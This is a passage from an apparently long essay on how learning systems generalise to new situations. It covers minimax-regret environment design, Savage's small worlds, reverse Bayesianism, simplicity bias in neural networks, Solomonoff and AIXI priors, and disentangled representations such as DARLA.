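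Dennis and colleagues also prove that the ideal version of the minimax regret rule selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. The proof assumes that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, with a larger gap between the two classes than within either. The rule therefore describes a desired generalisation in advance, without a model of how new mazes come into existence, and to that extent the result counts against Lehman and colleagues' claim. But the guarantee covers only the parameter settings that the developer supplied.

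The PAIRED experiments tested agents on mazes that people had designed to be difficult. PAIRED agents solved one of these, the Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and another, the Maze, in 18%. Agents from minimax adversarial training managed 10% and 0%, and agents from domain randomisation solved neither. Placing blocks at random would hardly ever produce such mazes, so an agent can become at least partly prepared for an arrangement that nobody described to it. Still, these mazes had the same blocks and the same kind of goal as the training ones, and adding something new, such as a locked door, would have required a new parameter.

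Another experiment tested agents slightly outside the training parameters. During training, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The test then changed physical properties such as the robot's mass, and agents trained with PAIRED coped better than those trained with minimax. Training against one disturbance can therefore help with another that the adversary never controlled, at least when both change the physics of the same body.

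Later work did add keys and doors. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, observe that in most randomly generated levels the agent can ignore the key and walk to the goal. In a few, the door blocks the only path to the goal, and the agent needs a quite different policy. Measuring regret exactly would identify these levels, but that requires knowing the best possible policy in each one. *TRACED* (2025) calls it intractable to hand-craft a training distribution that captures all real-world variability. It cannot measure regret exactly either, so it refines its estimate using the errors of a learned model of the environment.

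The usual substitutes for regret tend to miss the hardest levels. One gives high scores to levels where the agent did better than it expected. Another compares the agent with its own best result on the level, which doesn't help until it has had a good result. Mead and colleagues instead look for missed opportunities. Suppose the environment is deterministic and we know the current policy's expected return from every state. If the agent passes through a state where its reward so far plus its expected future reward exceeds the return expected at the start, the best policy must earn at least that larger amount. The difference is a lower bound on the regret. An agent that finds the key by chance and then wanders off would produce such a difference.

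In practice the agent's expectations are only estimates, and if they are too high, an impossible level can look promising. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. Their method did better than earlier ones, especially in large environments. But this safeguard also gives zero to solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

Poor estimates of regret can cancel the benefit of using it to choose training levels. In a game with keys and chests in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ordinary domain randomisation outperformed a method that kept and edited levels according to estimated regret. When a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly, the same method avoided learning the wrong goal at every positive proportion tested of levels that separate the intended goal from the unintended one. The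 paper also assumes that the designer can train on such levels and that the reward in them is reliable. In the version where a mouse looks for cheese, training could succeed even if the original generator always put the cheese in the corner, provided that someone had included random edits that could move it.

Unavoidable regret causes a different problem. If two mazes look the same to the agent but require opposite turns, no policy can do perfectly in both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that once the agent has reached the lowest achievable maximum regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent cannot improve, so learning stalls even if the agent could improve on other levels. The paper's refinement keeps the minimax regret guarantee and continues training the agent on those other levels, which makes better use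 of the designer's set of levels but does not enlarge it.

### Putting a probability on everything

Perhaps the designer needs only a probability for every event, without a list or limits. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event", and therefore rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He was following Savage, who held that a probability describes a person's preferences and need not come from recorded frequencies.

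Preferences between bets can reveal such a probability. Suppose the forager can choose between two bets with the same prize. One pays if a strange mushroom turns out to be poisonous, and the other pays if he draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If he prefers the mushroom bet when 20 balls are red and the urn bet when 40 are, he should be indifferent at some number in between. If that number is 30, his probability that the mushroom is poisonous is 30%. This method does not require knowing how often mushrooms of this kind have poisoned people.

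This is a serious argument against the view that we can have probabilities only where we have statistics. But not everyone's preferences fit the pattern. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that people often prefer known odds whichever way they are betting. A forager with this preference would choose a 50-ball urn over a bet that the mushroom is poisonous, and also over a bet that it is harmless, and no single probability accounts for both choices. Savage's followers can answer that the forager is inconsistent and ought to change his mind, but they still assume that he can describe what he is betting on.

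Savage did not think that anyone could apply his theory to everything at once. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and must decide what to do with a sixth. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away, and the egg is either good or rotten. Savage called such a simplified problem a small world. Without simplifying, a person would have to choose a plan for their whole life by considering every possible state of the world, which he thought ridiculous. He thought nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He admitted that he could not give criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience.

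Friedman's argument therefore rests on a theory that applies only after someone has picked out the relevant possibilities. Savage also admitted an early version of the difficulty that Lehman and colleagues describe. He had rules for acting consistently within a small world, but no general principle for deciding what to include in it.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, give the example of someone living before the wheel and write that "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." To bet on the wheel, that person would have to describe it, and anyone who can describe it well enough has already invented it.

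Yet a person living then could have bet that someone would invent *something* important within a century. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, gives the similar case of somebody 200 years ago wondering whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could hardly have thought of computer science, but could have reserved some probability for sciences nobody had imagined. Ngo suggests basing the amount on factors such as how long one has thought about the subject and how well one's earlier predictions turned out. So although the wheel example shows that we cannot give a probability to each specific invention, we can still give one to invention in general.

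Such a reserve affects decisions only if we also assign a value to the possibilities it covers. Suppose again that eating a deadly mushroom is as bad as missing a hundred meals, and that leaving a good one loses one meal. There is a 0.5% chance that at least one of the dangers the forager can think of is real. Eating then has an expected loss of half a meal and leaving the mushroom has an expected loss of nearly one, so he should eat it. Now suppose he reserves 5% for possibilities he has not thought of. If he assumes that these would lose him 20 meals on average, eating has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.5 meals, and he should leave the mushroom. If he assumes that they would do no harm on average, he should still eat it.

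Ngo remarks that uncertainty about possibilities we haven't thought of often makes little difference to what we do, because it is hard to act on a possibility we cannot picture. But the forager can act on such uncertainty without picturing the danger if he has reason to think that surprises with food are worse than missed meals, which he cannot learn from the 5% figure.

### When a new possibility appears

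An agent sometimes thinks of a new possibility and then has to fit it in among the old ones. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot do this, because it only shifts probability among possibilities that the agent has already assigned a probability.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones should keep their probabilities relative to one another. If the new possibility receives probability ε, each old possibility A changes according to

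P_new(A) = (1 − ε) × P_old(A).

For example, suppose the forager thinks a strange mushroom is either always safe (60%) or always deadly (40%). A friend then mentions mushrooms that are harmful only with wine. If he gives this new possibility 20%, he must multiply the old probabilities by 0.8. "Always safe" falls to 48% and "always deadly" to 32%, so the ratio between them is still 3 to 2. The rule does not determine the 20%. The rule also applies when a new distinction divides an old possibility into parts, whose probabilities must then add up to that of the old possibility.

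The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how we should compare the old ones. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she is working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. Say you think it 80% likely that they are having an affair and 20% likely that they are just friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had not crossed your mind. If they are planning a party, they are just friends, so reverse Bayesianism leaves friendship at 20%. But a party would explain the secrecy that made you suspect an affair, so most people would now think friendship much more likely than before.

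Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the old ratios should stay the same only if the new possibility has no evidential bearing on how likely the old ones are relative to each other. That seems right, and the forager's case shows how easily the condition fails. If he had feared the mushroom because a villager fell ill after eating it at a wedding, the idea of poisoning by wine should make him think "always deadly" less likely relative to "always safe". He would need to know something about weddings and wine to see this.

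Even where reverse Bayesianism works, it governs only what to believe after someone has thought of the new possibility. In later work from 2017, Karni and Vierø model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe. These people assign a probability to making such a discovery and feel hopeful or fearful about what they may find. The model helps represent a cautious forager, but it leaves open whether he is right to be cautious, since that depends on the world he lives in.

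### Does it help if the formalism contains everything?

The standard mathematics can represent all these things, including the frost, the dog and the wheel, because S can contain every possible state and C every possible environment. But including a possibility does not give a learner a reason to prepare for it.

Rare contexts barely affect an average return, as the rare levels with a displaced coin showed, and a context c* with zero probability in training does not affect it at all. Two agents that behave alike everywhere else get the same score, even if one would handle c* well and the other disastrously. Including c* in C therefore does not change what the agent learns. The agent may still do well in c* because of its inductive bias, whatever the size of C.

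Planning for the worst case gives weight to rare contexts, but it fails in a different way if C contains every possible context. Imagine a test with ten rooms in a row, each with four buttons of different colours. In every room, one button opens the door and the other three end the episode. Getting through all ten rooms earns 1 and anything else earns 0. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to choose the correct buttons. Suppose C includes them all.

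Under any policy, there is at least one arrangement in which the agent's chance of getting through is at most one in 4¹⁰. An agent that presses buttons at random has exactly that chance in every arrangement, so random pressing has the best worst-case payoff and the smallest maximum regret. An agent that always presses green, because green opened every door in training, does worse by both standards, since in some arrangements it has no chance. Most people would want the agent to try green first. To justify that, the designer must leave out some arrangements or give them less weight.

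Infra-Bayesian agents plan with a set of probability distributions instead of one, but someone still has to choose the set. In foraging or driving, a designer can often make these choices well from knowledge of the subject. Without such knowledge, the weights would have to come from something more general, such as a universal prior, which gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe. It would give "green opens every door" more weight than nearly all of the million arrangements.

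## Is the simplest model that fits the data the right one?

In the test with ten rooms, most people would want the agent to try green first because one short rule, "green opens every door", accounts for everything it has seen. Many scientists and engineers share this preference for simple explanations. It looks promising as a principle for new situations because nobody has to list the ways the world may change before applying it. Lehman and colleagues doubt that it is appropriate everywhere. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what makes one model simpler than another.

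### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers who call a model simple may mean any of these things:

| Meaning | A typical measure |
|---|---|
| Few parameters | The number of adjustable numbers, or weights, in the network |
| Small weights | The sum of the squares of the weights |
| A smooth function | How gently the output changes as the input changes |
| A short description | The length of the shortest program that computes the function |

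These measures can disagree. A small network might multiply its input by a weight w₁, replace any negative result with zero, and then multiply by a second weight w₂. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the sum of the squared weights is 2. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it is 100.01, although the network computes the same function. A network with a million weights, all zero, has many parameters but a constant output. The rule "odd-numbered doors are locked" is only four words long, but it is not smooth, because its answer changes from each door to the next.

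Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measure smoothness by splitting a function into waves of different frequencies. If a(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k, the complexity of the function f is

C(f) = Σ k·a(k) / Σ a(k),

which is the average frequency, weighted by strength. A function made of two equally strong waves, with frequencies 1 and 9, scores 5. They also recorded how well a standard compression method could shorten the list of a function's outputs, as a stand-in for description length. In networks with random weights, the two measures mostly agreed. The odd-numbered doors are an exception, because the list "open, locked, open, locked" has a high frequency but compresses very well.

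### Larger networks and more levels

In the CoinRun study that Lehman and colleagues cite on simplicity, Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent on either a fixed number of levels or an unlimited supply. The table shows the share of new levels the agents then solved.

| Training levels | Plain three-layer network | Deeper IMPALA network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 84.8% |
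| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% |

Besides dropout and the penalty on large weights, masking parts of the image with coloured rectangles improved the results, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining three of these methods worked only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of them, and it's not obvious that this has anything to do with simplicity.

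The largest network did best, even though a penalty on large weights also helped. A finding by Teney and colleagues can reconcile these results. They found that widening a network lets it represent more functions without changing how complex its functions tend to be, so a larger network need not learn a more complicated rule.

Cobbe and colleagues report that the agent with an unlimited supply of levels practised on about two million different ones. All the levels came from one generator, so even this agent never met a new kind of situation.

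### When the simplest extension was the right one

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, because its experiment tested combinations deliberately left out of the training data. It used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each image showed a large or small circle, in blue or red, on a light or dark background, giving eight combinations of these three attributes. The model trained on 50,000 images of a base combination and 50,000 of each of the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute. It then produced correct images of the other four combinations, which differ from the base in two or three attributes.

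To find out why, Ge and colleagues built a simpler version. They treated the eight combinations as the corners of a cube and trained a small network to return whatever point it received. The 400 training points lay around the same four corners as before. The network also returned the right points near the other four corners, although its training did not require this.

They then trained networks to give right answers near the four training corners and wrong ones elsewhere, using 400 points with correct answers and 400 points around the remaining corners with wrong ones. In 80 trials the wrong answers lay around randomly chosen locations, and in another 20 they lay around the wrong corners. A further series blended the correct map with a flipped one, which turns each coordinate x into 1 − x. The networks that gave wrong answers consistently had a larger sum of squared weights than the network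 trained only on the four training corners.

This comparison isn't entirely fair. The wrong networks had to fit twice as many points as the right one, half of them in places where the right one had no data, and fitting more points may by itself require larger weights. The blended series includes a better control, a network that learned the correct answers at all eight corners, but Ge and colleagues mainly compare the wrong networks with the one trained on four.

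The choice of training corners also helped. Suppose each output is a weighted sum of the three inputs plus a constant. Each output then has four unknown numbers, and the four training corners determine all of them. Returning the input unchanged is therefore the only such map that fits, so any other map that fits the training data has to be more complicated.

The diffusion model's training data included separate changes in each attribute, but the forager has only ever seen rings and spots together, so his data don't determine how to classify a mushroom with only one of them. Suppose he gives each mushroom a danger score of a × ring + b × spots, where "ring" and "spots" are 1 if the mushroom has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 means edible and 1 means deadly. Every deadly kind he knows has both features, so his data require only that a + b = 1. The choice with the smallest sum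 of squares is a = b = ½, which gives a new mushroom with a ring but no spots a score of ½, halfway between edible and deadly. If only the ring matters, the correct weights are a = 1 and b = 0, and the simplest rule that fits is not the right one.

### The theorem assumes that the truth is simple

Ge and colleagues also prove a general result. Let β stand for a model's parameters, ℓₙ(β) for its average error on n training examples and R(β) for its complexity, such as the sum of its squared weights. The learner chooses the β that minimises

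ℓₙ(β) + λR(β),

where λ determines how heavily complexity counts. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The correct relation between inputs and outputs is the same in the old and new situations, and some parameters β* describe it exactly.
- Of all the models that fit the training distribution as well as possible, β* is the simplest.
- Every other such model is more complex than β* by at least some amount Δ.

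Under some further technical conditions, and with enough data, the learner's extra error in the new situation, compared with that of β*, is at most about

(log n / n) × (A + B/Δ²),

where A and B depend on the problem but not on n. Ten times as much data reduces this limit to a little over a tenth. Halving Δ makes the second term four times as large, because the learner then finds it harder to tell the true model from its nearest rival. Another version of the theorem does without a fixed Δ, but requires that models almost as simple as the true one also have almost the same parameters.

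This shows how quickly a learner can find the simplest model that fits. It assumes that this model is the right one, which is the point in dispute. The assumption fails for a car that trains in America and then drives in Britain, because "keep to the right" is simpler than the correct rule. More American data would only bring the learner closer to the wrong rule.

### Simple features that mislead

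Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, examine what happens when a simple feature and a complex one both predict the right answer. They count a feature as simpler if a classifier using it alone would need fewer straight pieces in its boundary. For example, a classifier could use colour to tell white swans from bears with a simple boundary, but it would get polar bears wrong. Shape would be more reliable but needs a more complicated boundary.

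In one experiment, Shah and colleagues joined pairs of pictures. In one class, a handwritten zero appeared with a car; in the other, a handwritten one appeared with a truck. Either half was nearly always enough to tell the classes apart, and a network that saw only the vehicles was right 95.4% of the time. They trained four standard image networks on these pictures and tested them after shuffling one half at a time. Shuffling the vehicles had almost no effect, while shuffling the digits made the networks' answers useless, which showed that all four had relied entirely on the digits.

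This is not obviously a mistake, because the training data doesn't settle which half of the image should determine the label when a zero appears with a truck. Shah and colleagues argue that a network should then be less confident, since two good indicators disagree. Their networks stayed just as confident, so nothing in the output showed that the picture was unusual.

In another experiment, one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and several complex features were clearly better because they predicted it every time. The networks still used only the simple feature and were right on about 95% of new examples. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and made no errors.

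This result counts against the networks' simplicity bias more than against the principle of choosing the simplest model that fits. A rule based only on the simple feature was wrong 5% of the time, so it did not fit the data, and a learner that strictly followed the principle would have rejected it.

Shah and colleagues hypothesise that misleading features tend to be simple in real data too, which would explain many failures outside the training distribution, but their evidence comes from artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that such studies use partly artificial images because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". It defines the term for networks with one hidden layer and establishes that these networks have a simplicity bias.

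*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to pictures with four parts: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object or animal. Each part was enough to predict the label. Standard networks used only the digit, and did no better than chance when they had to rely on another part. Changing the random seed or adding common forms of regularisation made no difference.

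Teney and colleagues' remedy was to train a collection of networks at once and penalise any two for responding to the same changes in the input. Some of the networks then had to use patterns that ordinary training ignores. Someone still has to choose one of the networks, and Teney and colleagues argue that ordinary training data cannot guide this choice. If every photograph labelled "bird" also shows blue sky, for example, the label could just as well mean "sky". The person choosing could instead use a few examples from the new situation, or an expert's judgement about which features matter. The paper concludes that no regulariser or network architecture can replace this extra information, which supports Lehman and colleagues' doubts about universal heuristics.

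### Where networks get their preference for simplicity

Not all neural networks prefer simple functions, which gives us less reason to suspect that the preference reflects something deep about learning. In a 2024 paper, Teney and colleagues gave networks random weights, with no training, and measured the complexity of the functions they computed. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. With other activations, such as sine waves, greater depth and larger weights led to much more complex functions. Connections that skip layers lowered complexity, while multiplying signals together raised it.

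The preference therefore depends on the parts that engineers choose. They probably settled on these parts because the resulting networks worked on the problems they cared about, so the networks' success is weaker evidence for simplicity in general. But when Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference for any frequency, they found it practically useless.

They then tried tasks in which the correct function was not smooth. In one, the network had to classify several whole numbers by the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the remainder cycles more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks solved only the version with 10. They could fit the training examples for the other versions perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers tuned them to prefer higher frequencies. The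 remainder rule can be written as a short program, so a learner that preferred short programs rather than smooth functions might have found it.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such cases more systematically. They let an outer training loop adjust the shape of the activation function itself, looking for the shape that gave the best results on held-out data. For sorting images into classes, the search could barely improve on ReLU and sometimes rediscovered a smooth variant that engineers already used. In other areas, networks with new activation functions did better by learning more complex functions:

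- On 16 tables of real-world data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Adjusting the activation functions removed the gap.
- When networks had to estimate a digit's numerical value instead of choosing its class, they did worse on the same images, and new activation functions recovered some of the loss.
- On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single activation function trained on all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

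Most of these tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they mainly show that smoothness can mislead even within the distribution. One test did change the distribution, using pictures that joined a digit to a photograph, as Shah and colleagues had done. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and different activation functions could shift it towards either half of the picture. But to find those functions, Teney and colleagues had to use validation pictures in which only the desired half predicted the label. Even then, with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler half.

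The study also offers some evidence on whether we can predict where simplicity will mislead. Teney and colleagues picked their problem areas in advance, reasoning that the correct functions there change abruptly. In a table, for instance, changing Friday to Saturday may change the answer completely, while similar photographs usually have the same label. Their predictions were right, although networks already had a poor record in these areas. The best level of complexity varied among the tabular datasets, and the study lists predicting which network suits which data as an open problem. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also distinguishes among image tasks, instead of assuming that the bias helps with all of them.

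### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious principle in 1964. It covers every pattern that a computer program could produce and requires no knowledge of the subject, so it is a first principle even in the strict sense on which Lehman and colleagues' claim seems to depend.

Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program p of length |p| then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves its chance. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a sequence x the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with x:

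M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the totals for each possible continuation. It excludes programs that contradict the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can calculate M exactly, but we can still ask whether its predictions would be right.

Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that sequence prediction has a strong guarantee. If some program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program, however strange the pattern is.

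But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose the forager is choosing between two rules, "deadly if it has a ring" and "deadly if it has spots". In either of two languages, the words "deadly if it has" take 3 bits. They differ in which feature has a short name:

| | Language with a short word for rings | Language with a short word for spots |
|---|---|---|
| "Ring" | 2 bits | 5 bits |
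| "Spots" | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Ring rule | 5 bits, weight 1/32 | 8 bits, weight 1/256 |
| Spots rule | 8 bits, weight 1/256 | 5 bits, weight 1/32 |
| Ring rule against spots rule | 8 to 1 | 1 to 8 |

Both rules agree about every kind of mushroom he knows, so examining thousands more of those kinds won't change the odds between the rules. If he then finds a mushroom with spots but no ring, and considers only these two rules, he should think it 8/9 likely to be edible if he uses one language and 1/9 if he uses the other.

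The usual reply is that the choice of language stops mattering once there is enough data, and a theorem supports this. A program written in one language will run in another if one puts a fixed-length translator in front of it. Changing the language therefore changes both the length of the shortest program and the limit on the number of mistakes by no more than a constant. The forager can rule out one of the rules once he learns whether a single mushroom with spots and no ring is deadly.

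This is a good answer for someone who can watch many cases and tolerate a few mistakes, but a poor one for the first encounter with a new kind of mushroom, because there are no data on whether it is safe to eat until somebody eats it. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes, but not when they happen or how much harm they do. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program has more than m bits, the learner may be wrong on all of its first m predictions.

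In practice, not every preference depends on the language. "Green opens every door" will be shorter than a list of ten unrelated colours in almost any language people would use, because the list alone takes about 20 bits. The ring and spots rules differ by only 3 bits, so either could be shorter in a reasonable language. The forager may not have to settle which is shorter. If eating a deadly mushroom is as bad as losing a hundred meals, a 1/9 chance of death amounts to an expected loss of about 11 meals, so he should leave the mushroom whichever language he uses. But that advice depends on the stakes, which Solomonoff's principle does not include.

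### When the learner also has to act

The choice of language matters much more for an agent whose actions determine what it will observe. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI plans by choosing the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over environments. Leike and Hutter show that some universal priors make AIXI behave very badly, however long it runs.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". The construction assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it starts with any policy a computer can carry out.

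1. Describe a trap environment. It behaves just as the agent would otherwise expect while the agent follows the chosen policy, but pays nothing for ever after the first departure from it.
2. Give the trap most of the prior weight, and divide the rest among all the computable environments. Every environment still has some weight, so the prior is still universal.
3. Let the agent follow the policy. The trap and the agent's other expectations predict the same observations, so experience never changes their relative weights.
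4. At each step, leaving the policy looks almost worthless. The agent therefore continues as long as the policy promises more than some small reward, ε.

With ε = 0.1, the trap has about 91% of the weight, so leaving the policy is worth at most 0.09, while staying is worth more than 0.1. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI keeps following it and earns a third of the possible reward, although guessing at random would earn half.

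More data do not help here, because the agent never takes the actions that would produce informative data. The forager is in a similar position if he believes every unfamiliar mushroom is deadly. He'll never eat one, so nothing he experiences will correct him. That belief may keep him alive in his wood, but during a famine he may starve because he refuses mushrooms that are safe to eat.

One can object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind their examples are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank languages by the length of the programs other languages need to imitate them, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. One could instead require a language to have short translators to and from a reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference.

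Another remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploring looks bad under its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss a method that does this and eventually performs well on average in every computable environment, whatever the language. But the agent must first take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which for the forager would mean tasting every new mushroom.

### The weakest hypothesis

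In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still giving the right decisions in the known cases, rather than the one with the shortest description. He calls the number of decisions a hypothesis permits its weakness.

For example, the forager in the table knows what to do with four kinds of mushroom. He could eat or leave each of the other four, which makes eight possible decisions. The rule "leave it if it has a ring, and otherwise eat it" permits four of these. The rule "eat the kinds known to be edible and leave those known to be deadly" permits all eight, because it does not restrict what he does with the other four kinds.

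Suppose that any of the 2⁸ = 256 sets that can be drawn from these eight decisions could turn out to be the correct one. The ring rule permits everything in 2⁴ = 16 of these sets, while the weaker rule permits everything in all 256. In general, a rule that permits k new decisions permits everything in 2ᵏ sets, so the count is higher for weaker rules. Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, no other standard for choosing hypotheses does at least as well as weakness on every task and better on some. In his tests on binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

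The argument has some force against short descriptions, because a rule can be short and still make many commitments that the data do not support, as the ring rule does. But the proof counts a hypothesis as successful if it permits the correct decisions, even if it also permits wrong ones, and an agent has to pick one decision in each case. If we consider only rules that give exactly one decision for each unknown kind, each of the sixteen ways of completing the forager's table permits four new decisions. They are equally weak, so he cannot use weakness to choose between them.

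The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also close to the one behind the no-free-lunch theorem, and it is open to the same objection, that real tasks have structure. Arithmetic is highly structured, so a theorem that relies on this assumption does not explain why weak hypotheses did well there. The test problems used the same arithmetic operation as the training examples, so the experiment tested generalisation only to more cases of a familiar kind.

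Weakness also depends on a choice of language, since someone must decide which decisions to count as separate. Even if the forager adopts the weakest rule, it gives him information only about the mushrooms he already knows, so he still has to decide whether to eat the new one.

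## Do disentangled or causal representations extend correctly to new situations?

The forager's difficulty may come from how he describes mushrooms rather than which rule he prefers. If he remembers only "the ringed, spotted kind", a mushroom with a ring and no spots will match nothing he knows. If he records the ring and the spots separately, he can at least see that this mushroom combines familiar features in a new way. A disentangled representation, which keeps each factor in its own part, would give a network the same advantage. Researchers hope the network would then handle new combinations correctly without anyone having to list them.

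### Which factors are separate?

The informal definition assumes we know what the factors are. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, tried to define them through the changes that can happen in a world. Their example is a single coloured object on a grid. It can step left, right, up or down, and it reappears at the opposite edge if it steps off the grid. Its colour can also change in steps around a colour wheel. A horizontal step changes neither the object's vertical position nor its colour, and a change of colour doesn't move the object.

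Mathematicians call a collection of changes like these, which one can combine and undo, a group. The group G of this small world splits into three smaller groups, G = Gₓ × Gᵧ × G_c, for horizontal steps, vertical steps and changes of colour. Let f(w) be the code that a network produces when the world is in state w. The code is disentangled with respect to this split if it has three parts, (zₓ, zᵧ, z_c), and every change g = (gₓ, gᵧ, g_c) in the world acts on them separately:

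f(g·w) = (gₓ·zₓ, gᵧ·zᵧ, g_c·z_c).

Three dials would satisfy this. On a grid with four columns, a step to the right turns the first dial a quarter-turn and leaves the other two unchanged.

Some factors that seem separate are not independent under this definition. Turning a book 90° about one axis and then 90° about another leaves it in a different orientation than making the same turns in the opposite order. The definition therefore requires a single part of the code to represent rotations about all axes.

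The definition also allows splits that nobody would want. Suppose there are as many columns as colours, and call the object's column x and its colour c. We could take "step right" and "step right while moving to the next colour" as the two basic changes, since every change of column and colour is some combination of these. The code (x − c, c) is disentangled with respect to this split, because the first change affects only x − c and the second affects only c. To us, x − c is an odd mixture of position and colour, but position would be the mixture to someone who started from x − c and c, much as "green" would seem artificial to people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen".

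Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures of position and colour are possible. They assume that the structure of the world makes one split natural, and leave finding it to future work. They suggest that an agent could look for it by acting and noticing what stays the same, and *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that interaction is necessary. Li thinks that people partly decide what the components are, in *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (2021). We treat red, green and blue as primary colours because human eyes generally have three kinds of colour-sensitive protein, and an animal with four kinds might have four primary colours.

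### An agent that learns to see first

DARLA, the agent that Lehman and colleagues cite in support of disentanglement, learns its representation with a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, with some random noise, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from z. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

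The first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the image more accurately. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for this image, and p(z) is a fixed distribution in which each number independently follows a standard bell curve. D_KL measures how far q is from p, so the second term penalises putting information into the code, and β sets how strongly.

For example, suppose one number in the code records whether a mushroom has a ring, with a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. This number adds about 2.3 to D_KL, so it is worth keeping if it raises the first term by more than about 2.3 when β = 1, or 9.2 when β = 4. A high β therefore favours codes with a low D_KL, and such codes often use a separate number for each factor.

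A high β can also make the network drop small details that matter. In one of DARLA's environments, the decoder failed to reconstruct the objects the agent had to collect. Higgins and colleagues solved this by comparing images using another network's features rather than pixel by pixel.

They trained and tested DARLA in three stages:

1. The β-VAE learns from images without any rewards or labels.
2. The researchers freeze the β-VAE, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm learns a policy that uses its code.
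3. The agent enters a changed environment and receives no further training.

In a three-dimensional game, the agent gained a point for collecting a can or a balloon and lost one for a hat or a cake. During the second stage, it met balloons and cakes in both a green room and a pink room, but cans and hats only in the green one. The test put cans and hats in the pink room. In another task, a robot arm had to reach for an object. One test used new object colours and mostly new camera positions in simulation. A further test used a real arm.

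DARLA usually did significantly better than the next-best agent. Across tasks and algorithms, its median improvement over the ordinary algorithms was 2.7-fold. Agents whose vision came from an entangled β-VAE or another kind of autoencoder did worse, although they had seen the same images. In the game, one version of DARLA did better when its code was more disentangled, with a correlation of 0.6.

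This is good evidence that the method worked, but two features of the experiments limit what we can conclude about disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues varied disentanglement by changing β, which also changes how much information the code retains. In the robot tasks, DARLA used only 8 of the 32 available numbers, while the entangled model it was compared with used all 32. Discarding information may itself have helped the policy to ignore irrelevant details.

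The other limitation is that the combinations tested in the game, such as a can in the pink room, were new to the policy but not to the network that produced the code. Higgins and colleagues had trained that network, the β-VAE, on every kind of object in every room during the first stage, so that it would learn that objects and rooms vary independently. The robot tests were harder in this respect, because some object colours were new to the whole agent.

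### What the images leave open

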